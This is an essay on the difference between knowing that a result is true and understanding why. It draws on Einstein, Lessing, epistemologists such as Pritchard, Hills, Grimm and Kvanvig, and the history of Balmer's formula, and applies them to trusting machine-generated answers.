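# Having a Correct Answer and Understanding Why It Holds: Trust in Machine-Generated Results

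## The Einstein story and the distinction it illustrates

People constantly rely on results without knowing why they are true. An engineer takes a formula from a handbook, and a mathematician cites a theorem whose proof she has never read. Both may be right to do so, though neither could explain why the result holds. Philosophers therefore distinguish knowing *that* something is true from understanding *why* it is true. Computers have given this old distinction practical importance, because a program can produce a correct answer, sometimes with a complete proof, through steps that no person has followed. Whoever receives it has to decide how far to rely on it, and whether anything of value is still missing after the answer passes a check.

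In a story about Albert Einstein, someone offers him the finished equation he has been looking for. The equation is correct, and he does not doubt it, but he declines it because he wants to see why it holds, and he cannot learn that from the equation alone.

### What the record contains

No primary source for the story has come to light, so it is best read as a thought experiment. A related idea appears in *Imaginary Magnitude* by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, in which a supercomputer called Golem XIV lectures to human scientists. The narrator of the afterword recalls Golem's view that knowledge which arrives too early is worthless, because a student who cannot fit it to what he already knows perceives only the mismatch. Alchemists with a textbook of quantum mechanics, for example, would not have built reactors. Einstein's complaint is different because, unlike the alchemists, he could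 use what he is offered. He turns the equation down even though he could put numbers into it and compare the results with astronomical observations.

The real Einstein made one remark that resembles the story. In *Einstein, the searcher*, the Berlin writer Alexander Moszkowski (1921) asked him how he would have felt if his calculation of Mercury's orbit had failed. Astronomers knew that the orbit turns by about 45 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's mechanics allowed, and Einstein's new theory of gravity had to account for the difference. "That result could not be otherwise than right," he answered; his only concern had been to put it into a lucid form. Moszkowski warns that he wrote the conversations down from memory and did not keep to the exact words, so the remark is weak evidence. If it is accurate, Einstein trusted the number because he understood the theory behind it, whereas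 a person given only an answer has to start from the answer and work back to the reasons for it.

At least once, Einstein took a formula as given and successfully used it as evidence about why it held. Max Planck had found a law for how the radiation of a hot body is distributed over different frequencies, but physicists disagreed about what the law meant. According to a reconstruction in lecture slides from the University of Minnesota (2012), Einstein proposed at Salzburg in 1909 to reverse Planck's approach by treating the formula as correct and asking what follows from it. He calculated how the energy and momentum of the radiation must fluctuate if the law holds, and found two terms, one typical of particles and one typical of waves. He concluded that the next phase of physics would bring a theory of light that combines the two pictures.

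Einstein also welcomed other people's ideas. In 1919 Theodor Kaluza sent him a scheme for uniting gravity with electromagnetism by adding a fifth dimension. According to the American Physical Society, Einstein replied that the idea "would never have dawned on me" and told Kaluza, "I like your idea enormously." Three years later, Einstein and Jacob Grommer published a paper along similar lines. Unlike the offer in the story, Kaluza's included the reasoning behind the idea.

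### Lessing's choice, and two reasons for refusing

An earlier, documented version of the refusal comes from Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, the German playwright and critic. In *Eine Duplik* (1778), a pamphlet from a theological quarrel, he argued that a person's worth lies in the honest effort to reach the truth, because searching for truth, unlike possessing it, extends our powers. He then imagined a choice, which Quotewise gives in English. God holds all truth in his right hand and only the steady drive towards truth in his left, on the condition that the seeker will err for ever, and Lessing says he would humbly choose the left. The quotation site WIST (2015) prints the German text and corrects a common error about its source. Christopher Hitchens, who used the passage as an epigraph in 2007, placed it in the *Anti-Goeze*, a different set of Lessing's pamphlets.

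A short version of Lessing's thought, that the search for truth is more precious than its possession, is often attributed to Einstein. MacTutor's *Albert Einstein*, a page of quotations kept at the University of St Andrews, lists it as his without mentioning Lessing, and cites only volume 100 of the *American Mathematical Monthly*, which appeared in 1993, long after his death. Einstein credited Lessing when he ended a 1940 essay in *Science*, on the foundations of theoretical physics, with the saying. He offered it as a comfort to physicists who, like him, would not accept that nature is ultimately governed by chance. They had no finished equation and might never find one.

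Einstein could have two motives for refusing in the story. He might love the search and not want it spoiled, much as a chess player does not want to hear the solution to a problem, or he might think that the equation alone lacks something worth having. We could tell these motives apart if the stranger offered the equation together with a full explanation that Einstein could follow. If he loved the search, he would decline this too, perhaps more firmly, since nothing would remain for him to find, but if he wanted to know why the equation holds, he would gladly accept.

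Lessing sides with those who love the search. He argues that possessing the truth makes people passive, lazy and proud, and his chooser accepts permanent error in order to keep striving. The Einstein of the story makes no such sacrifice; he wants more truth than the stranger has offered. In the real Einstein, love of the search and desire for the truth are hard to distinguish. He spent years on unified theories of gravity and electromagnetism, usually finding the flaws himself. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that he doubted he would succeed but was convinced that somebody would someday. He may have loved the search, or he may have wanted the theory to exist, whoever found it.

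The claim that matters for machine-generated results is that a correct equation can lack something. If a bare answer is incomplete, everyone who accepts one goes without something, whether or not they enjoy puzzles. The history of special relativity supports this claim. The University of Pittsburgh's *General relativity* points out that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had worked out the theory's essential equations before Einstein. They interpreted the equations differently from Einstein, who derived them from the principles that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in uniform motion. Physicists count that as a large advance even though the central equations stayed the same.

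However, the equation's being incomplete would not justify refusing it. Someone who thinks it is incomplete can still accept it and keep looking for the reason it holds, now with one more known result to work from, as Einstein did with Planck's law. Refusing it makes sense only with a further assumption, such as Lessing's that people stop looking once they have the answer. That assumption is about human habits, and experiments can provide evidence about it. The incompleteness of a bare answer is a separate issue, which an example from school mathematics shows better than relativity does.

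### One rule, held in four ways

The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n* squared:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

Suppose a teacher tells a pupil this rule and nothing else. If the teacher is reliable on such matters, the pupil now *knows that* the rule is true, because her belief is true and she has good grounds for it. Her grounds are *testimony*, or someone else's word. She can immediately use the rule to find that the first hundred odd numbers sum to 10,000, without adding them up. She also *trusts* the rule, meaning that she relies on it further than she has checked it herself.

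She can then test it. The sum 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16, which is 4², but this proves the rule only for n = 4. More successful tests would make the rule more credible, but a pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. How much a test proves also depends on what else the pupil knows. If she already knew that the sum must follow some formula of the form an² + bn + c, successful tests at three values of n would prove the rule for every n, because two different formulas of that form can agree at no more than two values.

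Without that background she needs a proof, and the usual one goes by induction. The rule holds for n = 1, since 1 = 1². Now suppose that it holds for some number k, so that the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, and

k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)²

so the rule holds for k + 1 as well. It therefore holds for 2 because it holds for 1, for 3 because it holds for 2, and so on without end. This is a *verification*: a procedure that shows a result to be correct, whether or not the person who runs it sees why it is. The pupil no longer needs the teacher's word. But she can check every line and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. She had to have n² in hand before she could start, and the induction confirmed it without showing where anyone would have got it from.

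Now let her build a square in layers, writing in each cell the number of the layer it belongs to:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The square starts as a single cell. Adding three cells in an L around it makes a square of side 2, five more make a square of side 3, and seven more make this one, of side 4. To enlarge a square of side k, she adds k cells along one edge, k along the adjacent edge and one at the corner. That makes 2k + 1 cells, which is the next odd number. Adding the odd numbers in order from 1 always gives a square because each one is the number of cells that turns one square into the next.

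The pupil has to notice that this count works for every k. If she only looks at the drawing, she has just checked n = 4 again. The induction already contained the fact she needs, in the line k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)². A practised reader sees the growing square there, while a beginner sees a correctly expanded bracket. So the drawing adds no mathematics to the proof, but it can change what the pupil understands.

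She could also have the reason without grasping it. Suppose the teacher had added, "because the odd numbers are the L-shaped layers of a square", and the pupil can repeat the sentence but cannot draw the layers. She then *knows why* the rule holds, but only on the teacher's word. To *understand* why it holds, she must grasp how the result depends on its reason well enough to explain it, adapt it, and work out what would change if the reason changed.

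A good way to find out whether she does is to change the problem. Ask her for the sum of the first n even numbers. Each even number is one more than the odd number before it, so every layer gets one extra cell, and she can put it at the left end of the layer's horizontal arm:

```
1 1 2 3 4
2 2 2 3 4
3 3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4 4
```

The layers now have 2, 4, 6 and 8 cells, and the square has become a rectangle with n rows and n + 1 columns, so the sum is n(n + 1), here 4 × 5 = 20. She can also find 7 + 9 + 11. Those are the fourth, fifth and sixth layers of a square. Together they form a square of side 6 with a square of side 3 missing from its corner, so the answer is 36 − 9 = 27.

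The bare rule would arguably have been enough for both. Someone who had it only from the teacher could notice that the first n even numbers add up to n more than the first n odd numbers, and add n to n². The drawing made this step easy to find, but the pupil did not strictly need it. Cubes are a harder test. To enlarge a cube of side k by a layer one unit thick on three adjoining faces, she needs three slabs of k² small cubes, three rods of k, and one cube for the corner, for a total of 3k² + 3k + 1. Starting from k = 0, this gives 1, 7, 19 and 37, which must add up to a cube; their sum is 64, or 4³. The rule about odd numbers does not imply this, but a pupil who understands the reason behind the rule can apply it directly to cubes and discover a fact her teacher never mentioned.

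This gives Einstein a specific reason to refuse the stranger's equation. If he accepted it, he would be in the same position as the pupil who has heard the rule from a teacher she does not doubt. He would have the answer to every question the equation covers, but he could not tell which neighbouring questions have similar answers, or how the equation would have to change if one of the facts behind it were different.

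### The same offer from a machine

In an afternoon, a schoolchild can go from taking her teacher's word about odd numbers to using the cubes to see why the result holds, and the teacher can tell how much she understands. If a machine replaces the teacher and reasons better than anyone available to check it, the child can no longer count on reaching that understanding. She can always get the answer, but when the reasoning is beyond her, she needs other grounds for trusting it. For some answers, she can test a few cases. For others, the machine may supply a proof in steps small enough for a second program to check them all, which verifies the result even though no person has seen why it is true. An explanation will help her only if she can follow it and it gives the actual reason, not just a plausible one. When the machine reasons better than any checker, can a person still understand why an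 answer is true, or only verify it, have some grounds for trusting it, or simply have it?

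## What understanding adds to a correct answer

A person can have the correct reason for something and be unable to use it. Philosophers often illustrate this with Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire. The officer in charge of the fire crew tells the owner that faulty wiring started the fire. When the owner's young son asks what happened, his father gives him the same answer. The boy's belief is true and came from an expert through his father, so Pritchard grants that he knows why the house burned down. But the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down.

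The boy follows every word his father says. Competence with words is a separate subject, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* makes clear, and what he lacks has to do with fires. Suppose the fault was a loose connection behind the socket that served the kettle. A current that flows through a resistance produces heat at the rate

P = I²R

where I is the current in amperes, R the resistance in ohms and P the heat in watts. The kettle draws 10 amperes. A sound joint, with a resistance of perhaps a thousandth of an ohm, gives off a tenth of a watt, which nobody would notice. If the joint works loose and its resistance rises to half an ohm, it gives off 50 watts in a space the size of a pea. That can char the plastic around it and eventually set fire to the wall. An electrician who knows this can do many things with the words "faulty wiring" that the boy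 cannot.

### What a person who understands can do

Alison Hills has tried to say exactly what those things are. In her view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes, a person who understands why something is so has "cognitive control" over the relation between the fact and its reason. Hills breaks this control down into six abilities. Call the fact p (the house burned down) and its reason q (a joint in the wiring was loose). The electrician can

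1. follow an explanation of p that someone else gives. If the fire officer mentions that the socket had smelled of hot plastic for weeks, she sees how that fits;
2. explain p in her own words, without leaning on the officer's report;
3. conclude p, or that p is likely, from q. Had she found the loose joint a month earlier, she would have warned of a fire;
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. She would expect a corroded plug on a tumble dryer to overheat too, because the dryer also draws a heavy current. A bedside lamp that draws a twentieth of an ampere through the same bad joint would heat it by about a thousandth of a watt, and she would not worry about fire;
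5. supply q when she learns p. In the ruins, she looks for a joint that carried a heavy load;
6. supply a similar reason for a similar fact. When a neighbour shows her a scorched extension lead, she asks what was running on it and checks the contacts in the plug.

The boy can do a version of the fifth, since he says "faulty wiring" when someone asks him why the house burned. He cannot begin the fourth or the sixth.

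Hills's second ability may be too demanding. Adults can often follow an explanation, and would recognise it among several similar ones, but cannot repeat it. An experienced electrician might find faults quickly but explain them badly, and it would be odd to deny that she understands wiring. The fourth and sixth abilities distinguish her from the boy more reliably, because he cannot fake them by remembering a sentence.

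Grimm (2006) defends a similar view in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, using the example of a car whose dashboard gauges have all stopped working. A mechanic tells the driver that the ignition switch is bad. The driver has an excellent reason to believe this but cannot see how a switch could have that effect. The mechanic could explain every intermediate step, but Grimm argues that accepting those steps on the mechanic's word would not amount to grasping how the gauges depend on the switch. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he suggests that grasping is an ability to say what would have happened if things had been different.

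The electrician can answer such questions about the fire. If the kettle had been unplugged, no current would have flowed through the joint, and it would have stayed cold. At half the current, the joint would have given off a quarter of the heat. An ordinary circuit breaker would not have helped, because it trips when the current is too high, and a loose joint does not raise the current. None of this was in the officer's report. Grimm thinks people value understanding so highly because answers like these let them work out which changes would bring about what they want and which would prevent what they fear.

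### Luck and the Comanche textbook

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, then the kind of luck that undermines knowledge must also undermine understanding. Someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true belief and no reason to doubt it. Most philosophers deny that she knows the time, because she is right by accident. They call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made the problem famous in 1963.

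Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding survives this kind of luck. In a case of his that Grimm quotes, you read a textbook chapter on how the Comanches came to dominate the southern plains. The book is accurate, and you work out how the facts in it explain one another. But most other books on the subject are full of errors, and you could easily have picked up one of those instead. Nearly everything you believe about the Comanches would then be false. Because your beliefs are true only by accident, many philosophers would say that you do not know what you read. Kvanvig thinks you still understand it, because once your beliefs are true, understanding depends only on seeing how the facts fit together. He concludes that understanding cannot be a kind of knowledge.

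Kvanvig later considered a version of the case, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the book is wrong but the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. He accepts that even this reader can understand why the Comanches dominated the plains.

Grimm replies with an example in which Becky watches a blacksmith bring his hammer down on a chestnut, which shatters, and concludes that the blow broke it. She is right, but only because the smith forgot to heat his anvil. Normally he heats it until the chestnut is about to burst, then times his swing so that the hammer just grazes the chestnut as it bursts. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, Becky would have given the same explanation and been wrong. Grimm thinks it natural to deny that she understands why this chestnut shattered, for the same reason that we would deny that she knows why.

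He also points out that "luck" in the Comanche case could mean two different things. The author might be unreliable and happen to be right, or the author might be reliable while the other books on the shelf are not. Pritchard, who shares Kvanvig's conclusion, also separates these possibilities, so the three of them disagree in different places:

| The source | Other sources within reach | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm |
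|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Mostly reliable | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding |
| Reliable | Mostly unreliable | Understanding only | Understanding only | Both or neither, depending on the details |
| Unreliable, but right this time | Either | Understanding only | Neither | Neither |

Kvanvig's position is hardest to defend in the bottom row. Grimm invents a theory that barter economies make people competitive, and so good at war. Suppose the author reached this theory after looking at a single society. Even if it happens to be true, the author does not seem to understand why the Comanches dominated the plains. Grimm asks why we would need historians with careful methods if such guesses gave understanding whenever they were right.

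Pritchard avoids that problem, but his argument depends on the middle row, where it is doubtful that knowledge disappears. Grimm borrows an example from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria, and only one book has it right. People asked which child knows the capital tend to choose the one whose book says Vienna, although she got that book by luck. If she can know, so can the reader with the one good Comanche book, and the case no longer separates knowledge from understanding. We are less willing to say that the reader knows if she has just believed twenty other books full of lies, but then we also hesitate to say that she understands.

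Grimm's own argument has a weak step in the bottom row, where he says that if the careless author does not understand, it is very hard to see how the reader could. The father of the boy in the burnt house can tell an electrician next door why the house burned without understanding wiring himself, and she can understand more from his sentence than he does. Unlike the careless author, he has a chain of information that leads back to a competent investigation. So Grimm has to rest his case on the unreliability of the source alone, and Kvanvig can reply that he considers this irrelevant. A reader who grasped the lucky theory would, after all, have the abilities Hills describes with respect to it. Grimm would say that she understands how the story hangs together, as she might understand a novel, without understanding the actual Comanches. Studies of how people apply the word "understanding" do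 not settle the matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes their support for lucky understanding as mixed.

Finnur Dellsén makes a related argument. If someone correctly explains to you how a car engine works, and you later get misleading evidence that they are unreliable, Dellsén thinks this can destroy your knowledge but leave your understanding secure, since you can still trace how each part moves the next. That may be true, but you would now have reason to hesitate before acting on the explanation. The lucky Comanche reader has a similar practical problem, because the wrong books might have seemed just as coherent. Someone who gets an explanation from a machine that gives wrong ones just as fluently would have the same problem. Even if Kvanvig is right that such an explanation can produce understanding, the recipient needs other evidence that it is true.

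### Is knowing the cause already a little understanding?

Pritchard's burnt house supports a second argument, which does not involve luck. If the boy knows why the house burned but does not understand why, understanding must be more than knowing why. Bradford Skow gives a parallel example in which someone knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid. Skow thinks she must also appreciate how the acid turned it red to understand why it did.

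In later work Grimm objects that this sets the standard too high. If your eyes water while you chop onions, you seem to understand why, even if you know nothing about the chemistry. If understanding always required knowing the mechanism, we would lack most of the everyday understanding we think we have. Paulina Sliwa likewise thinks that a person in the boy's position understands something, though perhaps not much. On a view like hers, the electrician understands more because she knows more, including how joints come loose, how they heat up and what burns.

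A dilemma also weakens Pritchard's claim that the boy has all of the knowledge and none of the understanding. If the boy realises that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, he can already answer one what-if question, and it seems harsh to say that he understands nothing. If he does not realise this, it is unclear what he takes "because" to mean, and he may only be repeating words, in which case he does not know why the house burned either. Grimm is sympathetic to this argument, which a reviewer suggested to him about the ignition switch. There is still a very large difference between the boy and the electrician, whatever we call it.

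Kareem Khalifa goes furthest in explaining that difference as a difference in knowledge. He holds that understanding is knowing a correct explanation, and that it improves as this knowledge gets closer to what scientists achieve when they test explanations against their rivals. He accepts that understanding involves abilities but considers them nothing special. Emily Sullivan supports him with the example of a traffic light. To know that the light is red, you must be able to notice when it changes, so even the simplest knowledge requires an ability.

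This comparison overlooks the different roles the two abilities play. The driver uses her eyesight to acquire a piece of knowledge, which lets her do little that she could not do before. The electrician's ability to predict which other sockets are dangerous is part of what she gained by understanding the fire. Khalifa's account also has trouble with a student who has memorized a correct explanation from an excellent textbook. The student has good grounds for believing every sentence, so Khalifa would have to say that the student has knowledge, but of a low grade. That seems right if the student can say how the explanation proved better than its rivals, but much less convincing if the student can only recite it.

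Grimm's solution is to distinguish two ways of believing the same thing. One child may accept that 2 + 2 = 4 because her teacher says so, and another because she sees that it could not be otherwise. Both children know it, but the second child's belief includes a grasp of why it is true. Grimm proposes that understanding is this second kind of knowledge, and he agrees with Hills that it requires an ability that merely accepting an answer does not supply. For someone who receives only an answer, this agreement matters more than whether understanding counts as knowledge.

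### Passing understanding on

If I tell you that the next train leaves at 4:15, you know it too. If I explain type 2 diabetes to a class, the students may believe every word and still not understand the disease. Myles Burnyeat inferred from such contrasts that testimony does not pass on understanding in the way it passes on knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons that others have offered. Linda Zagzebski thinks each person has to do the "seeing" for herself. Hills thinks understanding is an ability, and we rarely give people abilities by telling them things.

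But sometimes being told why seems to be enough for understanding, as when I ask why you are late and you say "traffic". Kenneth Boyd and others explain this by what the listener already knows. I know about roads and queues, so one word is enough, whereas the class may know nothing about insulin. Boyd also replies to Zagzebski that nobody else can do my believing for me either, yet people can still give me knowledge.

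The burnt house fits this explanation well. The electrician next door can reason from the words "faulty wiring", but the boy can only repeat them. To help him understand, his father would have to teach him what the electrician already knows, perhaps by letting him feel a lamp's bulb warm up when current flows through it. So testimony can produce understanding, but how much depends on the listener, and even a skilled or sincere speaker cannot make up for everything the listener lacks. Pritchard notes that listeners usually realise this. Someone who hears that the moon's gravity causes the tides will normally ask how, because she is still curious after being told the cause.

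Hills uses the same point to explain why it seems odd to settle a moral question by deferring to someone else. A person might stop eating meat just because a trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong. Even if the friend is right, the person cannot say why eating meat is wrong, or whether the reason applies to fish. Hills thinks that we want understanding in moral matters, and that a friend's verdict cannot give us that.

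### Explanations that are not quite true

Kvanvig and Grimm assume that what a person understands has to be true. In Grimm's example, a short circuit stops a refrigerator, and someone then unplugs it for fear of fire. If you find the cord unplugged and think that is why the refrigerator stopped, you are mistaken, so you do not understand why it stopped, however clear the matter seems.

Catherine Elgin challenges the assumption with examples from science. If you block the tip of a syringe and slowly push the plunger until the air inside has half its former volume, the pressure doubles. The usual explanation treats the air as an ideal gas, a swarm of points that fly about freely and exert no forces on one another except when they collide. When they have half as far to travel, they hit the plunger twice as often and so push twice as hard. In the law that follows,

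PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, with R a constant. At a fixed temperature, halving the volume of a given amount of gas must therefore double its pressure. The law ignores the fact that real molecules take up space and attract one another at a distance. Elgin concludes that an account can give understanding without being true. She compares it to a paint sample in a hardware shop, which can show the customer what a colour is like even if it differs slightly from the colour on the wall.

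Michael Strevens gives a different account of why it is useful to assume, falsely, that gas molecules do not attract each other. On his view, the assumption draws attention to the fact that these attractions make no difference to the behavior in question. A scientist can set them to zero because they hardly affect the result. At everyday temperature and pressure, nitrogen departs from the ideal gas law by less than a tenth of a per cent.

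Suppose one student literally believes that molecules never attract one another, while another knows that they do but that the attraction is negligible in a syringe. Both can explain why the pressure doubles, but only the second can expect nitrogen to turn into a liquid when it gets very cold, because the attraction holds a liquid together. A false model is therefore safest when its user knows where it fails, and that knowledge has to be true. This favours Strevens's view, at least for simple gases.

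Angela Potochnik makes a stronger case for Elgin's side. She argues that most systems scientists study contain too many interacting causes for anyone to take in. Scientists have to distort the rest of a system to see one pattern clearly, and nobody could grasp an account with no distortions. She and Strevens may disagree less than they appear to. Potochnik wants to explain the behaviour of a particular gas in all its detail, which the ideal gas model misrepresents, while Strevens wants to explain only the general fact that the gas expanded, and for that the model leaves out nothing important.

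### Understanding as compression

The ideal gas law also replaces an endless list of pressures and volumes with one equation. Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed that understanding consists in this kind of compression. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, summarises the idea as having a compact representation of the relevant structure, from which one can recover information about the thing understood. The electrician who remembers P = I²R can calculate the heat produced in a hundred different joints and in the next one, whereas someone who has only memorised the hundred values has no answer for the next joint.

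The proposal explains why a good explanation feels economical and why understanding comes in degrees, since someone who understands more can recover more from less. It also explains what idealisation achieves, which is to shorten a description by leaving out details that make no difference. But a short description is useful only to someone who can unpack it. A compressed computer file, for example, contains everything in the original, but a reader can learn nothing from it until a program expands it.

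A more serious difficulty is that a bare equation is already highly compressed. If compression were enough, the physicists who disagreed about the meaning of Planck's law would already have understood the radiation. Wilkenfeld could answer that they understood how the radiation was distributed over the frequencies but lacked a compact account that yields the law itself along with other facts. This is a reasonable answer, but it means we always have to ask what a person has compressed. Einstein in the story would have a short description of the planets' motions but no shorter description from which the equation follows.

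### Logics of knowing why

Logicians have recently tried to state the difference between knowing why and understanding why in symbols. Their starting point is an ordinary logic of knowledge, in which a person knows p if p is true in every situation that she cannot rule out. They add explanations as objects, and write t : p for "t explains p". With K for "she knows that" and ∃t for "there is an explanation t", the order of the symbols makes a difference:

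K ∃t (t : p)

∃t K (t : p)

In the first line, she knows that p has some explanation, while in the second, there is a particular explanation that she knows is right. The boy was in the first position before he asked his father, since he assumed that something must have caused the fire, and in the second afterwards. Wei uses the second line to describe how an earlier system defines knowing why. The same explanation has to explain p in every situation that she cannot rule out, so a list of possible causes is not enough. If she can say only that lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line started a forest fire, she does not know why the forest burned.

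For understanding, Wei's own earlier logic requires a second explanation on top of the first:

∃t₁ ∃t₂ K (t₂ : (t₁ : p))

Here t₁ explains p, and t₂ explains why t₁ explains p. In the burnt house example, t₁ is the loose joint and t₂ is the law that relates current, resistance and heat. This captures Pritchard's complaint about the boy and Skow's about the litmus paper.

Wei's 2026 paper adds degrees of understanding. The first standard amounts to knowing why, and the second is ordinary understanding. Higher standards lead up to an ideal that requires meeting every finite standard. The paper's formal language also has a symbol for "i understands why p better than j does". Agents don't automatically understand logical truths, even simple ones; those that count as self-evident have to be specified in the model.

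Wei proves that the rules of the system are sound and complete, meaning that one can derive every conclusion that follows from given assumptions and no others. If the number of levels has a fixed limit, a mechanical procedure can also decide whether any formula is valid. In that case the comparison symbol is not strictly needed, because one can express the same comparison by listing the possibilities. With three levels, "Ann understands better than Bob" means, roughly, that Ann reaches at least one of the three levels that Bob does not. Without a limit, the list of possibilities never ends, so the symbol is indispensable.

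Suppose Ann meets the first standard, the second, the third and so on forever, but falls short of ideal understanding. These infinitely many assumptions contradict one another, but any finite number of them could be true together, since Ann might meet every standard they mention and fail a later one. An ordinary proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the assumptions and can't derive the contradiction. Wei therefore needs a system with infinitely long proofs for the full language, and shows that no ordinary system would be complete.

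These results clarify how claims about understanding fit together, but they can't be used to determine when someone understands. Wei leaves open what makes one standard more demanding than another. The earlier definition also counts a slightly better informed boy as understanding, which is doubtful. His father tells him that a loose joint started the fire, and that it did so because current heats a resistance. He believes both statements on good authority, so he has both explanations and satisfies the definition. But he may still not understand, like Grimm's driver, who accepts every step on the mechanic's word. The formula has no symbol for the ability to use an explanation.

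### The feeling of understanding

People often notice that they understand something because it suddenly seems clear. J. D. Trout has argued that understanding is only this subjective feeling, and that it has no value as evidence. He traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and hindsight, which can make a wrong explanation as satisfying as a right one. Decades earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hempel similarly warned that an answer can resolve someone's puzzlement without meeting the standards of science, which require that it be testable. Conspiracy theories, for example, satisfy many people without meeting those standards.

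Michael Friedman replied that a state can have a psychological side without being merely subjective. Knowing something requires believing it, and belief is psychological, but no one concludes that knowledge is merely subjective. Henk de Regt then distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that neither guarantees the other. The person with the unplugged refrigerator has the feeling but does not understand. An electrician who has fixed hundreds of loose joints may understand the next one perfectly without having the feeling.

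This answers Trout's claim that understanding is nothing more than the feeling of understanding, but his criticism of the feeling still stands. It also counts against Zagzebski, who held that nobody can understand without being aware of understanding, and that we can trust this awareness more than almost any other state of mind. She may be right about grasping the meaning of a concept. But Grimm's refrigerator example shows that the awareness can be mistaken about events in the world, and experiments on familiar devices such as bicycles suggest that it often is. The abilities Hills describes are a better guide to whether someone understands because another person can test them, for example by asking the electrician about the tumble dryer and then examining its plug.

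### With only the answer

Suppose a program analyses the electricity readings from a house and tells the owner, correctly, that the kitchen socket will start a fire within a month. It gives no reason. She can replace the socket and save the house, but the philosophers would each find something missing:

- For Pritchard, she has neither the cause nor any idea of how it would lead to a fire.
- For Hills, she cannot explain the danger or reason from it to similar cases, such as the socket in the garage.
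- For Grimm, she cannot say what would make a difference, for instance whether it would be enough to unplug the kettle.
- For Kvanvig, she has a single fact with nothing to connect it to. He would not mind if she had learned it by luck.
- For Sliwa and Khalifa, she lacks further knowledge: what the correct explanation is and, for Khalifa, why it is better than its rivals.
- For Elgin, she has no model of the wiring to think with, not even a simplified one.
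- For Wilkenfeld, she has no compact rule from which to work out other answers, so she must ask the program about every socket separately.
- In the logic of knowing why, she may know that some explanation exists, but there is no explanation that she knows to be the right one.

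## When a correct answer is enough and when it is not

Whether a bare answer is enough for the woman with the dangerous socket depends on what she means to do with it, so before relying on it she should ask three questions:

1. Will I use the answer only within the range where someone has tested it?
2. If it is wrong, will I notice, and can I undo the damage?
3. Will anyone change the conditions, or build something further on the answer?

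Suppose engineers have tested the warning program in thousands of houses wired like hers. She can act on every warning without knowing the reason, because a false alarm costs her only the price of a socket. But a missed fault could start a fire, so she should not treat the absence of a warning as proof that the wiring is safe. If she installs solar panels, which change the current in the house, the old tests may no longer apply, and she needs either new tests or an electrician.

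### Balmer's formula

Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, which show up as separate coloured lines when a prism spreads the light out. By the 1880s physicists had measured these lines very precisely, but nobody knew why they fell where they did. In 1885 Johann Jakob Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, found a formula for them by looking for simple ratios between the measurements. In modern units it is

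λ = B × m² / (m² − 4), with B = 364.56 nanometres and m = 3, 4, 5, …

For m = 3 the fraction is 9/5, and 364.56 × 9/5 gives 656.21 nanometres, a red line. For m = 4 the fraction is 16/12, which gives 486.08 nanometres, a blue-green line. Anders Ångström had measured these lines at 656.21 and 486.07 nanometres. Across the four lines that Balmer started from, the formula was off by at most about one part in 40,000.

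Balmer's formula also gave a fifth line, at 396.97 nanometres, which he had never heard of. He thought that either the temperature was wrong for hydrogen to emit this line or the formula did not hold generally, and he could not tell which. Then a colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that astronomers had already measured more hydrogen lines, some in the light of white stars. The formula fitted these to within a tenth of a per cent. By the end of the century, observers of a solar eclipse had extended the list to 29 lines, and the formula still worked.

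The formula was enough for recognising hydrogen in starlight because astronomers used it on the same series of lines that others had tested. If it had failed, they would have seen a line in the wrong place, and nobody would have been harmed.

Balmer got into difficulty when he tried to extend it. He suspected that the 4 was really 2², and that other whole numbers in place of the 2 would give further series of hydrogen lines. If we put in 3 and keep B as it is, the line for m = 5 should lie at 364.56 × 25/16, or 570 nanometres, in the yellow. Balmer knew that nobody had seen any such series, and supposed that it needed unusual temperatures and pressures. But we can also write his formula as

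1/λ = R × (1/2² − 1/m²), with R = 4/B

If we replace the 2 with a 3 in this version, the line for m = 5 moves to 1,282 nanometres, in the infrared. Friedrich Paschen found it there in 1908, and hydrogen has no line at 570 nanometres, where the other version puts it. The two versions give the same wavelengths when the number is 2, so every measurement Balmer had supported both equally. The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg had arrived at the better version by comparing the spectra of many elements. Someone could therefore choose the right version without knowing why it held, but not from Balmer's formula and its successes alone.

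Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, explained why Balmer's formula holds. In his model the electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, and the atom gives off light when the electron drops from a higher orbit to a lower one. The energy that binds the electron in orbit n is proportional to 1/n². The light carries away the difference in energy, so a drop from orbit m to orbit 2 gives Balmer's lines. The 2 in the formula is the number of the orbit where the electron lands. Bohr could also calculate R from the mass and charge of the electron and Planck's constant. Using the imprecise figures of the time, he came within about 6 per cent of the measured value.

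His model also gave an answer for atoms other than hydrogen. The binding energy grows with the square of the charge on the nucleus. Helium has twice hydrogen's nuclear charge, and a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons has a single electron left, like hydrogen. Its lines should therefore follow the same rule with 4R in place of R. For drops from orbit k to orbit 4, this gives

1/λ = 4R × (1/4² − 1/k²) = R × (1/2² − 1/(k/2)²)

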